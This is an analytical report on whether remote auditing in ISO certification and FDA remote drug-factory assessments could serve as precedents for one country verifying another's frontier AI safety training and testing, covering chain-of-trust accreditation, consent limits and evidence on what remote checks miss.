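# Remote audits and virtual witnessing as precedents for monitoring AI development from abroad

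## The question and the terms it needs

In a remote audit, the auditor checks whether an organisation is keeping to a standard or an agreement without visiting its premises. The auditor relies on documents, video calls, shared screens and data from instruments at the site. Certification bodies, drug regulators and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) all do some of their checking remotely, and did more of it during the COVID-19 pandemic. Virtual witnessing is a related practice in which someone watches an event, such as a test, live by video or screen feed. Both are possible models for checking AI laboratories in countries that would rather not admit foreign inspectors.

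Suppose two countries agree that every frontier model, meaning an AI system near the limit of what anyone can build, will go through a set course of safety training and a set list of tests before release. A developer in one country finishes a model and reports that it has done both. The other country must decide whether to believe the report, but the agreement gives it no right to station people at the laboratory. Its officials have the report and perhaps a video link or a login that shows some of the developer's files. The party doing the checking is the verifier. The developer is the host, and so is its government where it controls access.

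The verifier has to find out whether the safety training took place, whether the tests ran as agreed and gave the reported results, and whether the model on sale is the one that was tested. It also has to consider whether the developer has a model it never mentioned.

No such agreement exists. In September 2026, the United States and China set up an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, as ChinaTechNews.com reported in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November, their presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government has announced any arrangement for inspecting the other's laboratories. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint paper published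 in November, that mutually acceptable arrangements still need research, testing and work with the authorities.

### What there is to check

An AI model of this kind is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which a program uses to turn an input into an output. A training run sets the weights. Thousands of specialised chips process an enormous body of text and other data for weeks or months, adjusting the weights a little at each step. The run leaves behind code, configuration files, logs of how the error fell, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved along the way.

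The first training run produces a model that is good at continuing text and not much use for anything else. Developers then put it through post-training, which consists of smaller rounds of training on chosen examples and graded answers that make the model follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Most of what a treaty would call safety training happens in this phase. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls the phase fine-tuning and places it between the initial training and inference, the use of the finished model. Post-training costs little compared with the first run, and a developer can do more of it at any time, including after the testers have finished.

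Finally, in pre-deployment tests, testers give the model questions and tasks to learn, for instance, whether it will help someone attack a computer network. They keep the transcripts and scores. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists three main difficulties in letting one country test another's model. The testers must be testing the correct model, the process must not leak either side's secrets, and the tests must measure what they are supposed to measure. Better access does not help with the third, because the science of testing models is young.

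Everything described so far exists as digital records, which someone with the right permissions can copy perfectly, edit, or produce after the event. The data centre, by contrast, is a building full of chips, cables, cooling equipment and power lines, and it stays where it is. The staff are physical too. A verifier can meet them, and they know things that may not be in any file.

For this reason, much of the writing on AI verification concentrates on chips. Harack and colleagues argue that computing hardware is easier to control than data or algorithms because it is a physical asset, whereas a host can rarely prove that it has not copied a dataset. But the same chips can run almost any computation, so a satellite picture can show the rough size of a data centre but not what it computes. A person standing next to the rack cannot see the computation either. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025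 that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, though they thought five years of serious effort would probably change that.

An inspection would therefore combine physical and digital checks. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes inspectors who catalogue the identifiers on chips, compare them with a declared inventory and look for signs of tampering. They would also read the chips' activity logs and the records of large training runs. At the developer's offices, they would check that the company runs authorised code and has carried out its model evaluations properly, and they would interview key personnel. The paper mainly covers how to catch forbidden training runs and forbidden data centres. It leaves to future work how to confirm that a developer performed a required set of tests, which is the problem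 in the case above.

### Audit, inspection, certification, accreditation

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard vocabulary from the two main international standards organisations, defines an audit as a process of obtaining relevant information about something and evaluating that information objectively to determine how far the thing fulfils specified requirements. An inspection is an examination that determines whether the thing conforms to detailed requirements or, where the inspector uses professional judgement, to general ones. For example, an inspector at an AI laboratory might compare the serial numbers in a rack with a declared list, while an auditor might work through the laboratory's testing procedure and check a sample of past tests to see whether staff followed it.

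Neither definition requires anyone to be physically present. The standard expressly allows an inspection to be based on indirect observation and instrument output. Some drug regulators, however, do not count a remote examination as an inspection.

Certification is a statement by an independent body that requirements have been met. Accreditation is a statement by another body that the certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in its work. A certificate for an AI laboratory would depend on both the certifier's judgement of the laboratory and the accreditor's judgement of the certifier. A consultant who works for the developer and under its control is not independent in this sense. ISO/IEC vocabulary classes the consultant's check as a first-party activity, the same as a check by the developer itself. A rival government fits this scheme awkwardly because it is independent of the developer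 but has a large stake in the result.

In general, any such statement of conformity is called an attestation. In computing, the word more narrowly means a signed statement, often made by a chip, about what software or workload is running. Most writing on AI verification uses this narrower sense.

An audit also needs requirements fixed in advance. An auditor can compare the evidence with a clause that names the training method, the test set, the number of attempts per question and the pass mark, but not with one that only requires "adequate safety training". The difficulty of checking a foreign laboratory therefore depends partly on how precisely the negotiators write the requirements.

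### Hosts that want to pass and hosts that want to deceive

Most audits concern hosts that want to pass. Such a host may be careless or disorganised, and it will tidy up before the auditor comes, but it does not keep a false set of records. Its failures are honest errors, such as skipping a test, running it on last month's version of the model, or losing the log. An auditor who checks enough reasonably well-kept records will find a good share of these errors, because nobody has hidden them.

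A host that wants to deceive a verifier knows what the verifier will look at and prepares it. Harack and colleagues base their analysis on states that try to demonstrate compliance to each other while looking for ways around the checks. Cryptographers call this kind of party a covert adversary, one that follows the rules only as far as the risk of being caught requires.

A deceiving host wants to create a false reassurance, in which the verifier concludes that all is well when it is not. An honest error that the auditor misses can have the same effect, but a later audit may well correct it, whereas a deceiving host will try to make the false reassurance last. This can leave the verifier worse off than having no check at all, since a government that believes the other side is complying may slow its own work or drop other precautions. The usual evidence for remote audits is that they find about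 as many problems as visits do. If the hosts in the sample wanted to pass, that finding shows how well remote audits catch honest errors, but it is weak evidence of how well they catch deliberate deception.

A verifier cannot tell from secrecy alone which kind it faces. Harack and colleagues give the example of Saddam Hussein, who kept obstructing United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would expose how his security apparatus worked and so help foreign powers that wanted him gone. An AI developer has trade secrets to protect, and its government may run military work in the same data centre. Either could refuse a reasonable request while fully complying with the agreement.

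The hardest property to establish is completeness, which means that the evidence covers everything relevant, including sites and records the host would prefer to hide. A host can show a verifier the model it has, but no single piece of evidence would show that no other model exists. Harack and colleagues describe the usual ways to address this. Agreements require the host to declare its sites and activities, which gives the verifier specific claims to test, and the verifier separately searches for anything left undeclared. The verifier can also exploit the fact that computing power is finite.

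The last idea is to limit how much work could be hidden by subtracting the chip-hours a verifier can account for from the total available. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in thirty days (10,000 × 24 × 30). If the verifier can confirm what 7 million of them were used for, any hidden work in that building used at most 200,000. That may be enough to rule out a large undeclared training run. It is much less useful for ruling out a short round of post-training that removes the safety behaviour after the tests, since a job of that size could fit within the remaining 200,000. The calculation also covers only chips that the verifier knows about.

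### What presence lets a verifier do

Arms control treaties provide for several degrees of on-site presence short of a permanent office. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia provided for 18 on-site inspections a year. Its predecessor, START I, had continuous monitoring at certain facilities. The chemical weapons treaty allows challenge inspections, which a party that suspects a violation can request at short notice. Wasil and colleagues cite all of these as possible patterns for monitoring AI.

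Harack and colleagues distinguish an inspector from an assessor, who judges compliance from whatever information they are given access to. Someone who monitors a laboratory through a screen risks becoming only an assessor. How far that happens depends on which of the following abilities the remote tools preserve.

1. Choosing where to look. A visitor can ask for the next door along the corridor, or a different rack. Over a video link the verifier can ask too, but an employee of the host carries the camera, and the host's administrators decide which systems a login reaches.

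2. Sensing directly. An inspector's eyes and ears, and any instruments the inspector has brought, do not pass through the host's cameras or network. A hall that is supposed to be idle is hot and loud if it is not.

3. Arriving unannounced. Surprise limits the time for preparation. Between countries it usually means short notice, since inspectors need visas and flights, but a day's warning is still very different from six weeks'.

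4. Talking to staff privately. Wasil and colleagues recommend regular face-to-face interviews because a determined host could block employees from contacting a verifier by any other route. On a video call nobody can be sure who else is in the room. Harack and colleagues are less hopeful about interviews when the stakes are high, as the host can keep witnesses out of reach or hire only people it trusts.

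5. Taking samples. The verifier removes something and examines it where the host has no control, for example a chip, or a batch of log entries that the verifier picked. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports a four-level scheme for AI audits whose top level includes destructive testing of hardware samples. The researchers who devised the scheme regard that level as not yet feasible.

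6. Noticing the unexpected. Remote evidence mostly answers questions that the verifier thought to ask. Somebody walking through a building may see a cable that runs into a room missing from the floor plan, or forty desks for a team of twelve.

7. Installing and checking instruments. Scher and Thiergart's low-technology method for keeping track of chips starts with inspectors who visit, count the chips and put up security cameras. IAEA inspectors likewise examine the seals on nuclear material during their visits, looking for signs that someone has opened them. Monitoring from a distance can therefore depend on someone having been there first, and on someone going back.

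On-site inspection is a strong tool that states could use for AI now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as currently deployable, and Scher and Thiergart expect that physical access can often substitute for technical methods that are not ready. It is also labour-intensive, and periodic visits leave long gaps. Wasil and colleagues list ways to defeat it: a host can conceal hardware, doctor the logs, or finish the work in an organisation that never registered as an AI developer. Inspectors on site have a fair chance of finding concealed hardware. Being there helps less with doctored logs, which look the same on a screen in the laboratory as on one abroad, and a visit to the declared developer may not reveal the undeclared one.

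## Remote auditing in ISO certification

Certification bodies were auditing companies partly from a distance well before the pandemic, and they have had international rules for it since 2008. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, publishes the standards but issues no certificates. The best known, ISO 9001, covers quality management, meaning the policies, routines and records a company uses to keep its work consistent. A company that wants a certificate hires a certification body, which audits its management system and decides whether to certify it. Customers often require certification. *Certification bodies' interpretation and application of the ISO 19011 audit process guidelines* links the popularity of ISO 9001 to its use as a condition in business tenders.

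### The chain of trust

A buyer in Canada who receives a certificate from a supplier in Vietnam has probably never heard of the certification body that issued it. To address this, an accreditation body, usually a national one, checks the certifier by reviewing its files and watching its auditors at work. Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another. Those that satisfy their peers join a mutual recognition arrangement, so a certificate from a certifier accredited by one member is also recognized in the other members' countries.

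The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran this arrangement for certification until 1 January 2026, when a single new organisation replaced both IAF and its counterpart for laboratories, ILAC, according to Global ACI's *Communication to Regulators about Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* (2026). The rules discussed below carry IAF's name because IAF wrote them before it closed.

Mutual recognition lets a buyer or a government rely on a check carried out entirely by people from other countries. A local auditor usually visits the supplier. An AI agreement could work in a similar way. A domestic certifier would enter the laboratory that foreign inspectors are not allowed to enter, and foreign peers would examine the body that accredits the certifier. This arrangement depends on the local auditor being free to report what they find. A government has little reason to pressure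 an auditor who is checking a maker of car parts, but it has more reason to do so when the auditor is checking a frontier AI developer.

### How a remote audit runs

Initial certification has two stages. In stage 1 the auditor reads the documentation and judges whether the company is ready. In stage 2 the auditor checks whether people work as the documents describe. Surveillance audits follow, normally once a year, with a full reassessment in the third year. Any of these audits can be partly remote. IAF's *Remote Auditing Activities for Accredited Food Safety Certification* (2020), which a working group issued early in the pandemic, describes the steps.

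The certifier first does a risk review to decide whether a remote audit can meet its objectives at the company. It considers whether the right staff will be available, whether the records exist in electronic form, and whether both sides can use the same software. If remote work can meet only some of the objectives, the certifier must write down how it will meet the rest, and must consider a visit.

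The certifier and the audited organization then agree on the technology. If video will show employees, the certifier has to consider privacy law and make sure they have consented. The audit plan sets out which activities will take place remotely and with which tools.

Document review is the easiest part of an audit to do remotely, since the company can share its screen or send files. Paper records are more awkward. In Quality Magazine's *Remote Quality Management System Audits*, an ISO 9001 auditor describes audits in 2020 in which staff held sheets of paper up to the camera. The auditor later worked with companies to scan their documents before the audit.

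Auditors conduct interviews by video call. For the tour of the premises, an employee carries a smartphone or wears a camera while the auditor watches and asks questions, much as buyers of industrial equipment watch factory tests by video. On a farm, a drone can carry the camera instead. ISO's *CASCO STAR COVID-19 survey 2020* (2020) also mentions satellite images and "sampling by proxy", in which someone else takes the sample on the auditor's behalf.

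At the end of a remote audit, the auditor records any nonconformities, which are failures to meet a requirement, just as after a visit. The working group's guidance limits how these findings can be used. In food safety, the findings of a remote audit cannot by themselves justify granting or renewing a certificate, but a critical finding can lead to suspension. It makes sense to treat remote evidence from an AI laboratory the same way. A screen feed can show definitively that the developer skipped an agreed test, but a feed on which everything looks right is much weaker evidence of compliance, because the developer chose what to put on the screen.

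### The current rules

Accredited certifiers have to follow a nine-page document called MD 4 whenever they use communication technology in an audit. IAF (2025) issued the third version in January 2025 with an application date of 30 January 2026, four weeks after IAF itself had ceased to operate. IA-UK's *The Ultimate Remote ISO Audit Checklist*, a company's guide for businesses preparing for certification, treats it as mandatory from that date. MD 4 does not oblige anyone to audit remotely. For a certifier that does, these are the main requirements:

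- The certifier and the company must agree to the use of the technology, in line with information security and data protection rules, before the certifier uses it.
- If they cannot agree, or if the security measures are not in place, the certifier must use other methods.
- The certifier must document the risks and opportunities that the technology brings for the effectiveness of the audit, and how it manages them.
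- The certifier must check beforehand that everyone involved has the necessary equipment, and the audit plan must state how and how far the audit will rely on it.
- Auditors must be able to use the technology, and must know how it may affect the validity and objectivity of the information they gather.
- The report must state how far the certifier used the technology and how effective it was in achieving the audit's objectives.

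MD 4 does not limit how much of an audit can be remote. It lists preventing abuse among its objectives but leaves the methods to the certifier's risk review. It contains no procedure for confirming that a video is live, that a shared screen shows the system the company really uses, or that the records were not written just before the audit.

ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for the use of remote auditing methods in auditing management systems* (2024), known as TS 17012, provides guidance rather than requirements. It defines a remote auditing method as one used to conduct audit activities from anywhere other than the location of the organisation being audited. An auditor can also work from one of the company's sites and examine another remotely. According to the scope clause, remote methods are "not intended to replace on-site audit methods" but are a tool for auditing effectively and efficiently. The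 clause is less restrictive than it sounds, because the document supports fully remote audits as well as on-site and hybrid ones.

ISO then moved this material into its general handbook for auditors, ISO 19011. The fourth edition, *Guidelines for auditing management systems*, was published in May 2026. According to its foreword, the two main changes from the 2018 edition are expanded guidance on remote methods, which incorporates the content of TS 17012, and an annex extended to cover remote methods and virtual locations. A marked-up comparison of the two editions shows that ISO also adopted the 2024 definition of a remote auditing method. The revision puts no new obligation on certifiers, because ISO 19011 mainly addresses companies that audit themselves or their suppliers, and a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, governs certification audits.

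### From a yearly visit to no fixed limit

The first version of MD 4 was much stricter. IAF (2008) wrote it for what it called computer-assisted auditing techniques, which meant teleconferences, web meetings and electronic access to a company's documents. A certifier that wanted to do more than 30% of the planned on-site auditor time remotely had to justify the plan and get specific approval from its accreditation body. Someone also had to visit the company in person at least once a year, whatever technology the certifier used. IAF said the controls were partly meant to prevent excessive commercial pressure from compromising certification.

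In 2015 the accreditation bodies adopted similar methods for their own checks on certifiers. IAF's *Principles on Remote Assessment* (2015) presented these methods as a complement to traditional oversight that would let an accreditation body witness more locations with about the same resources.

The second version of MD 4, which IAF's members approved in June 2018, dropped the 30% threshold and the yearly visit, so these general limits were gone before the COVID-19 pandemic. The text that IAF (2023) later reissued also no longer mentions commercial pressure, though it still refers to avoiding abuses. Some fields kept stricter rules. For example, the 2015 requirements for certifying information security systems retained the 30% threshold and the need for approval.

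When the pandemic stopped travel, certifiers turned to remote methods on a large scale, and IAF answered their questions in a series of published rulings. IAF (2020) required a certifier to evaluate every applicable requirement before certifying a new client, so it could not audit partly remotely, issue the certificate, and finish on site within six months. Scheduled recertification work could be postponed for up to six months. Under another IAF ruling, a certifier that could not assess a company's processes effectively by remote means was to narrow or withdraw the certificate.

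Other bodies relaxed their rules on remote auditing. For occupational health and safety, IAF had been about to restrict remote techniques to reading documents and interviewing staff, so that auditors would have to examine the control of physical risks in person. IAF (2020) suspended that restriction for the duration of the emergency. An IAQG notice provided for fully remote audits under the aerospace industry's scheme. India's accreditation body, NABCB (2021), allowed certifiers to do even an initial audit entirely remotely if the risk was low, but required an additional visit to inspect critical manufacturing operations.

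Guidance from UKAS (2021), the British accreditation body, drew on pandemic experience to set out how certifiers could mix remote and on-site work in more normal conditions. It suggests that the remote part of an initial audit or a reassessment should not normally exceed 25% for high-risk clients, 33% for medium-risk ones and 50% for low-risk ones, though certifiers can exceed these limits with evidence. A later surveillance audit may be fully remote, but the next audit must then include a physical part. A certifier that takes over mid-cycle has to base its plan on the previous certifier's, so that the company doesn't end up with two remote surveillance audits in a row. LRQA, a certification body, tells its clients that, as a rule of thumb, up to half of an audit can be remote if the audit lasts at least two days.

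The UKAS guidance also confirms that a certificate need not state what type of audit led to it. The audit report must state how much of the audit took place over video, so the certifier and its client know this, but a customer who sees only the certificate does not. A government relying on a certificate for a foreign AI laboratory would need the report as well.

### How much remote audits find

Most of the evidence on remote certification audits is opinion. The largest survey, by IAF/ILAC/ISO (2021), gathered 4,320 responses, including 2,451 from people whose organisations had undergone a remote audit or assessment in the previous year and 1,258 from people who had carried one out. The three bodies asked the second group whether a remote audit, given an ideal set-up, provides as much confidence as one on site. Of those respondents, 37% agreed, 43% somewhat agreed and 20% disagreed.

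IAF's *Use of Remote Techniques Supported by Joint Survey* (2021) reported that a large majority felt remote activities gave as much confidence as on-site ones. That is true only if "somewhat agree" counts as agreement. Only just over a third of the auditors agreed without reservation, and the question assumed good preparation, sound technology and a reliable internet connection.

Respondents who had been audited were more comfortable with remote audits. Of these, 56% disagreed that the remote audit had been less effective than a traditional one, and only 16% fully agreed. They are not well placed to judge, because a company learns what the auditor found but not what else a visiting auditor would have found. When asked what they would prefer once pandemic restrictions ended, 60% of all respondents chose a mix of remote and on-site auditing, 21% a traditional visit and 19% a fully remote audit.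 Regulators, who have to rely on other people's audits, made up 2% of the sample.

*Prevalence and types of non-conformities identified in on-site vs remote audits*, a study by the certifier Preferred by Nature, compares the average number of environmental, social and systems nonconformities found per audit on site and remotely. It covers more than 20,000 audits from 2018 to 2022 against the sustainability standards of the Forest Stewardship Council and the Rainforest Alliance. Auditors found more nonconformities on site, up to four times as many depending on the category, and Preferred by Nature concluded that on-site work was irreplaceable.

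The gap is large, but some of it may come from the choice of sites. Certifiers generally visit the riskier sites and audit the safer ones remotely, so remote audits would find fewer problems even if they were equally thorough. "Up to four" is also the largest difference, not the average. Forests and farms are also unusually hard to audit through documents. An auditor visiting a plantation can see where workers sleep and which trees are missing, while an auditor of a software company mostly looks at files, whether on site or remotely.

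A better test would be to send two teams to the same companies, one remote and one on site, without letting either see the other's findings. Even that test would mostly measure how well each method catches honest errors. Neither the survey nor the sustainability comparison shows how often remote auditors notice deception.

### Is an AI laboratory a virtual site?

For organisations with no premises worth visiting, IAF's MD 4 defines a virtual site as an online setting where a company does its work or delivers a service, and where staff can take part from any location. A note excludes processes that must happen in a physical environment, such as warehousing, manufacturing, physical testing laboratories and the installation or repair of physical products. A virtual site counts as a single site when the certifier calculates the length of the audit. If an audit covers a virtual site, the documentation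 must say so and identify the activities performed there.

Much of an AI developer's work fits this definition well. Staff who do post-training or run safety tests start jobs on a distant cluster of chips and read the results, which they could do from home. A remote audit of these activities misses little except private conversations and whatever an auditor might notice in an office.

The data centre is different because its staff have to install chips, replace failed ones, run cables and control who enters the hall, none of which they can do online. That work belongs to a physical site under the note to the definition.

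It is less clear whether the training computation belongs to a virtual site or a physical one. It runs on machines in a building, but so does any online service, and an earlier version of MD 4 gave a company intranet as an example of a virtual site. Relying on servers in a physical location therefore cannot be enough to exclude an activity from a virtual site. On the most natural reading, a certifier could accept training and testing as activities of a virtual site and treat the data centre as a separate physical one. If the developer rents its computing power from a cloud company, the data centre might come into the audit only as a supplier.

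This division is sensible for ordinary certification but leaves a gap in verifying an AI agreement. The online environment contains the evidence that the developer ran the agreed tests. Evidence that no second environment holds another version of the model has to come largely from the physical side, through chip counts and records of what each chip was doing. An auditor who examines only the virtual site takes the developer's word that it is the right one. A certificate covers the sites and activities named in it, and the company proposes that list when it applies. The certifier can object if the list is misleading, but has no duty to search the country for an undeclared data centre.

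### Consent, payment and fraud

MD 4 requires the certifier and the company under audit to agree in advance on the use of remote methods. This does no harm in certification, because if the company refuses, the certifier uses other methods, which usually means sending someone. A company that also refuses the visit gets no certificate and may lose the customers who demanded one. When a government checks a foreign laboratory, however, an agreement on remote methods gives it no right to visit, so the same requirement would let the host veto the check by declining the video link or the login. To copy MD 4 safely, negotiators would have to add a right of access or a penalty serious enough to matter to the host.

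The other common complaint is about payment. The company usually pays the certifier and can switch to another, so a certifier that finds too many problems may lose a client. A critic of the industry writing in Quality Digest summarizes the arrangement as "you pay, you get the certificate" and complains that firms exposed for falsifying inspection data keep their certificates. This is one writer's opinion, but IAF also expressed concern about commercial pressure in 2008, which suggests that the incentive is real.

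Accreditation exists partly to counter that incentive, and it works best when the people in each layer see things for themselves. During the pandemic, IAF allowed a certifier's evaluator to observe a new auditor remotely, provided that the remote audit could fully replace a physical one. An accreditation body that could neither watch an audit nor delay could examine the certifier's office work instead. Each concession was reasonable in 2020, but together they made it possible for everyone in the chain to rely on the same camera, held by the same employee, without any of them having been inside the building.

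Certifiers can fairly answer much of this criticism by pointing out that certification was not designed to catch determined fraud, such as carefully forged test results. An auditor looks at a sample of records over a few days to judge whether a management system exists and broadly works. IAF's food safety guidance, following ISO 19011, lists "adequate cooperation from the auditee" among the conditions for a feasible audit. If the auditee does not cooperate, the auditor should call off the audit rather than investigate.

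The answer works as a defence of certification, but it also shows the precedent's limits. A remote audit on the ISO pattern could find a cooperative developer's honest mistakes, such as a missing test or a muddled record, at modest cost and with only a small on-site part. But the procedure assumes cooperation, which can't be taken for granted if the developer or its government intends to mislead.

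## Remote assessment of drug factories and clinical trials

Drug manufacturers cannot opt out of inspections by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A manufacturer that refuses one may lose the American market, not just a certificate as with an ISO audit, because the agency can have its products stopped at the border. The FDA uses this power largely on foreign sites, which made up 58% of the establishments registered to make drugs for the United States in September 2023. During the pandemic, the agency had to oversee most foreign sites remotely for about two years. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes how it did this.

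### Records requests and video tours

The FDA calls any examination it conducts entirely remotely a remote regulatory assessment. According to its guidance *Conducting Remote Regulatory Assessments* (June 2025), these generally do not count as inspections, which require officers to physically enter the premises. The agency has two kinds of remote assessment for drug factories, but only one is legally mandatory for companies.

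The mandatory tool is the remote records review, which Congress authorized in 2012. The FDA sends a form describing the records it wants and why, and the company must supply them by a deadline, such as 15 days, or 30 if they need translating. The request can cover anything an investigator could read on site, such as batch records, test results or the contents of a database. A company that refuses may be breaking the law. The FDA has sent warning letters to manufacturers that ignored a request or answered it inadequately, and has placed some on import alert, which allows its staff to detain their products. Two Chinese makers of drug ingredients received such letters for refusing requests, according to *FDA warns Chinese API manufacturers for refusing records requests, quality oversight*, an article from the news service of RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff.

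The FDA's voluntary tool is the remote interactive evaluation. Investigators talk to the company's staff by video call, look at documents on a shared screen and watch a livestreamed tour of the factory. The company must consent before the evaluation starts and can withdraw at any point. The FDA has said it will not take enforcement action solely because a company declined.

This difference matters most when an investigator wants to see something that the company would rather not show. FDA officials told GAO that the agency can take regulatory action if a factory refuses to let a visiting investigator photograph a piece of equipment, but not if staff on a video tour refuse to point the camera at it. The refusal on video still suggests that the factory may have something to hide, and the FDA can respond by sending an inspection team.

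The same rule discourages live conversation during mandatory records reviews. All six industry groups that GAO interviewed thought these reviews would go faster with a phone call or a virtual meeting. FDA officials said that adding a live conversation would turn a mandatory review into a voluntary evaluation, which the company could decline. Investigators were therefore reluctant to suggest a call, and most of the exchange took place by email. In each of its budget requests from 2023 to 2025, the FDA asked for authority to require live evaluations.

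FDA still had no such authority in late 2025. *Alternative Tools* (2025), its final guidance from September, covers factories named in pending drug applications. Live evaluations remain voluntary under the guidance, but FDA warns that declining one may delay the decision on the application, which gives companies a strong reason to agree. Every live evaluation of a drug factory that FDA carried out from 2021 to 2023 concerned either an application or a request for emergency authorisation, so in each case the company was waiting for FDA's decision.

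The FDA could rely on companies' consent because it controlled something valuable to them and could send inspectors if they refused. A government checking a foreign AI developer without a right to visit has at most the first advantage. It could bar a model from sale in its market until the developer completed a live evaluation, which would put it in roughly the FDA's position. But this would give it no leverage over models the developer never meant to sell there, which may be the ones that concern it most.

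### What the FDA did when travel stopped

The FDA carried out 977 foreign drug inspections in fiscal 2019 (October 2018 to September 2019), the last full year before the pandemic. It paused most inspections in March 2020, and the number fell to 374 that fiscal year and 59 in 2021. Foreign inspections began to return to normal in March 2022, and the total rose to 276 that fiscal year and 621 in 2023. India and China, which have the most factories, lost the most inspections. Inspections in India fell from 305 in 2019 to 9 in 2021. In China, where travel restrictions lasted longer, they fell from 167 to 25, then to 17 in 2022.

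The FDA filled part of the gap with records reviews. Before the pandemic, it had used them in place of visits for only ten establishments, all in places with travel warnings. In fiscal 2021 it carried out nearly 600 to gather information it would normally have collected on an inspection. About half concerned foreign sites, so there were roughly 300 foreign reviews compared with some 900 missing foreign inspections. The agency did not treat the reviews as equivalent to inspections, but used them to inform decisions on drug applications and to plan later inspections.

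The FDA also sent narrower requests to many companies at once. In 2020 it found that some hand sanitizers contained methanol, which is toxic, and it sent about 700 records requests to check whether manufacturers were testing for contaminants. It sent about 170 more after contaminated cough syrups and similar medicines were linked to over 300 deaths abroad, mainly of young children. Remote tools seem best suited to this kind of checking, because the question was specific and the FDA could act on a poor answer alone. An AI agreement could include a similar power to demand the records of a specific safety test from every developer at once.

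The broader reviews went less smoothly. Companies often could not tell which documents the FDA wanted, and some sent large volumes in the hope of including them. Of the ten current and former investigators GAO interviewed, three said the volume was a problem and three said companies had sent the wrong documents.

The FDA carried out only nine live evaluations in fiscal years 2021 to 2023, all at foreign factories. Officials said that staff in the United States had to work through the night to match business hours in Asia, some calls needed interpreters, and thick walls or manufacturing equipment blocked the Wi-Fi. A more basic problem, they said, is that the company controls the video, so investigators can see only what it shows them and cannot be sure that the view is complete.

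Officials told GAO that a remote assessment with the same scope as an inspection took about as long, excluding travel, and mostly needed the same investigators. They would rather spend that time on site. All ten investigators also preferred visits, except in limited circumstances, such as an application from a company with a good record.

Ten people are a small sample, and GAO says their views cannot be generalised. People who have made a career of inspecting factories may also overrate it. But their wish to keep inspecting in person is still some evidence, because they had good reasons to like remote work. FDA officials named travel as the biggest cause of investigators leaving the job, and described one who spent 41 hours in transit to reach China for a Monday inspection. In June 2024, seven of the nine investigator posts in the agency's China office were vacant.

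### The fall in data-integrity findings

In drug regulation, data integrity means that a company's records are complete and true. Lapses range from carelessness to forgery, and are the field's closest equivalent to an AI developer doctoring its test results. If remote assessments miss these lapses, they are a much less useful precedent for a verifier who suspects deception.

RAPS's *Remote inspections prompt drop in data integrity citations in FY2021* reported figures that an FDA officer, Maan Abduldayem, presented at a conference in March 2022. The agency's warning letters to drug manufacturers cited data-integrity lapses 32 times in fiscal 2019, 24 times in 2020 and 5 times in 2021. The drop seems to count against remote inspection, and Abduldayem said that "this highlights the importance of physical inspection of sites".

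The evidence behind the letters changed almost completely between 2020 and 2021, although the total number of letters stayed nearly the same. The counts below are calculated from Abduldayem's percentages.

| Basis for the warning letter | Fiscal 2020 | Fiscal 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | 79 | 22 |
| Test of a product sample | 2 | 48 |
| Records request | 0 | 10 |
| Refusal of a records request | 0 | 2 |
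| All letters | 81 | 82 |
| Letters citing data integrity | 24 | 5 |

Hand sanitizer accounts for much of the shift. Letters to companies in Mexico rose from 3 to 43 because of the FDA's action against adulterated sanitizer, while letters to companies in India fell from 16 to 2. Finding methanol in a bottle provides good evidence against the manufacturer, but it doesn't show whether anyone at the factory backdated a notebook. Most of the 2021 letters therefore came from a method that could not have detected a data-integrity lapse.

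By a rough calculation, the smaller number of inspection-based letters in 2021 is enough to explain most of the drop in data integrity citations. If all 24 citations in 2020 came from inspections, about 30% of that year's 79 inspection-based letters cited data integrity. At the same rate, the 22 inspection-based letters in 2021 would have produced six or seven citations, and the actual number was five. The published figures do not show what kind of evidence those five were based on, but if they all came from inspections, the rate was 23%, and chance alone would produce a result that low about three times in ten.

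GAO's figures show a similar effect in the opposite direction. In fiscal 2021, 30% of the FDA's inspections ended in its most serious classification, up from 13% in 2019. The share rose, though the number of serious cases did not, because the agency was making few routine visits and concentrating on sites where it already suspected a problem.

The drop does show how the FDA's oversight as a whole performed. When the agency largely stopped visiting and relied on samples and records instead, it caught far fewer companies with missing or falsified records, and there is no reason to think that companies had become more honest. The comparison is relevant because a government deciding how to monitor foreign AI laboratories would be choosing between whole programmes of this kind.

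It is much weaker evidence about how a remote assessment compares with a visit to the same factory. Nobody assessed the same set of factories both remotely and in person. The evidence includes few live evaluations, the remote tool most like an inspection, because the FDA carried out only nine in three years. Later figures fit the simpler explanation that inspections lead to warning letters. RAPS reported that both foreign and domestic inspections had increased significantly since the pandemic, and that warning letters following them had risen substantially.

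Records requests are still likely to do poorly against fraud. RAPS's examples of data-integrity violations, taken from a letter to an Indian manufacturer, include missing batch records and the destruction of retained samples, which are portions of each batch that a factory keeps for later testing. A company that receives a records request by email has days or weeks to write the missing record. It would have more trouble replacing destroyed samples before an investigator already in the building asks to see them.

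For the 48 letters based on samples, the FDA could obtain and test the product, so it did not have to trust the manufacturer's account. A foreign government could get round the problem in a similar way, by testing an AI model that is on public sale and comparing its behaviour with the developer's reported results. This would help to show whether the released model behaves as promised, but not how the developer trained it or whether the developer has other models it has not released.

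Some evidence from the pandemic is more favourable to remote inspection. In an industry survey, over 90% of companies reported no change in inspectors' findings. However, the survey has the same weakness as the audited companies' answers in IAF's certification survey, and a company that had successfully hidden something would also report no change. Britain's medicines regulator carried out more than 750 remote inspections, which shows that a regulator can run such a programme on a large scale, but not what the inspections missed.

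### What the regulators concluded

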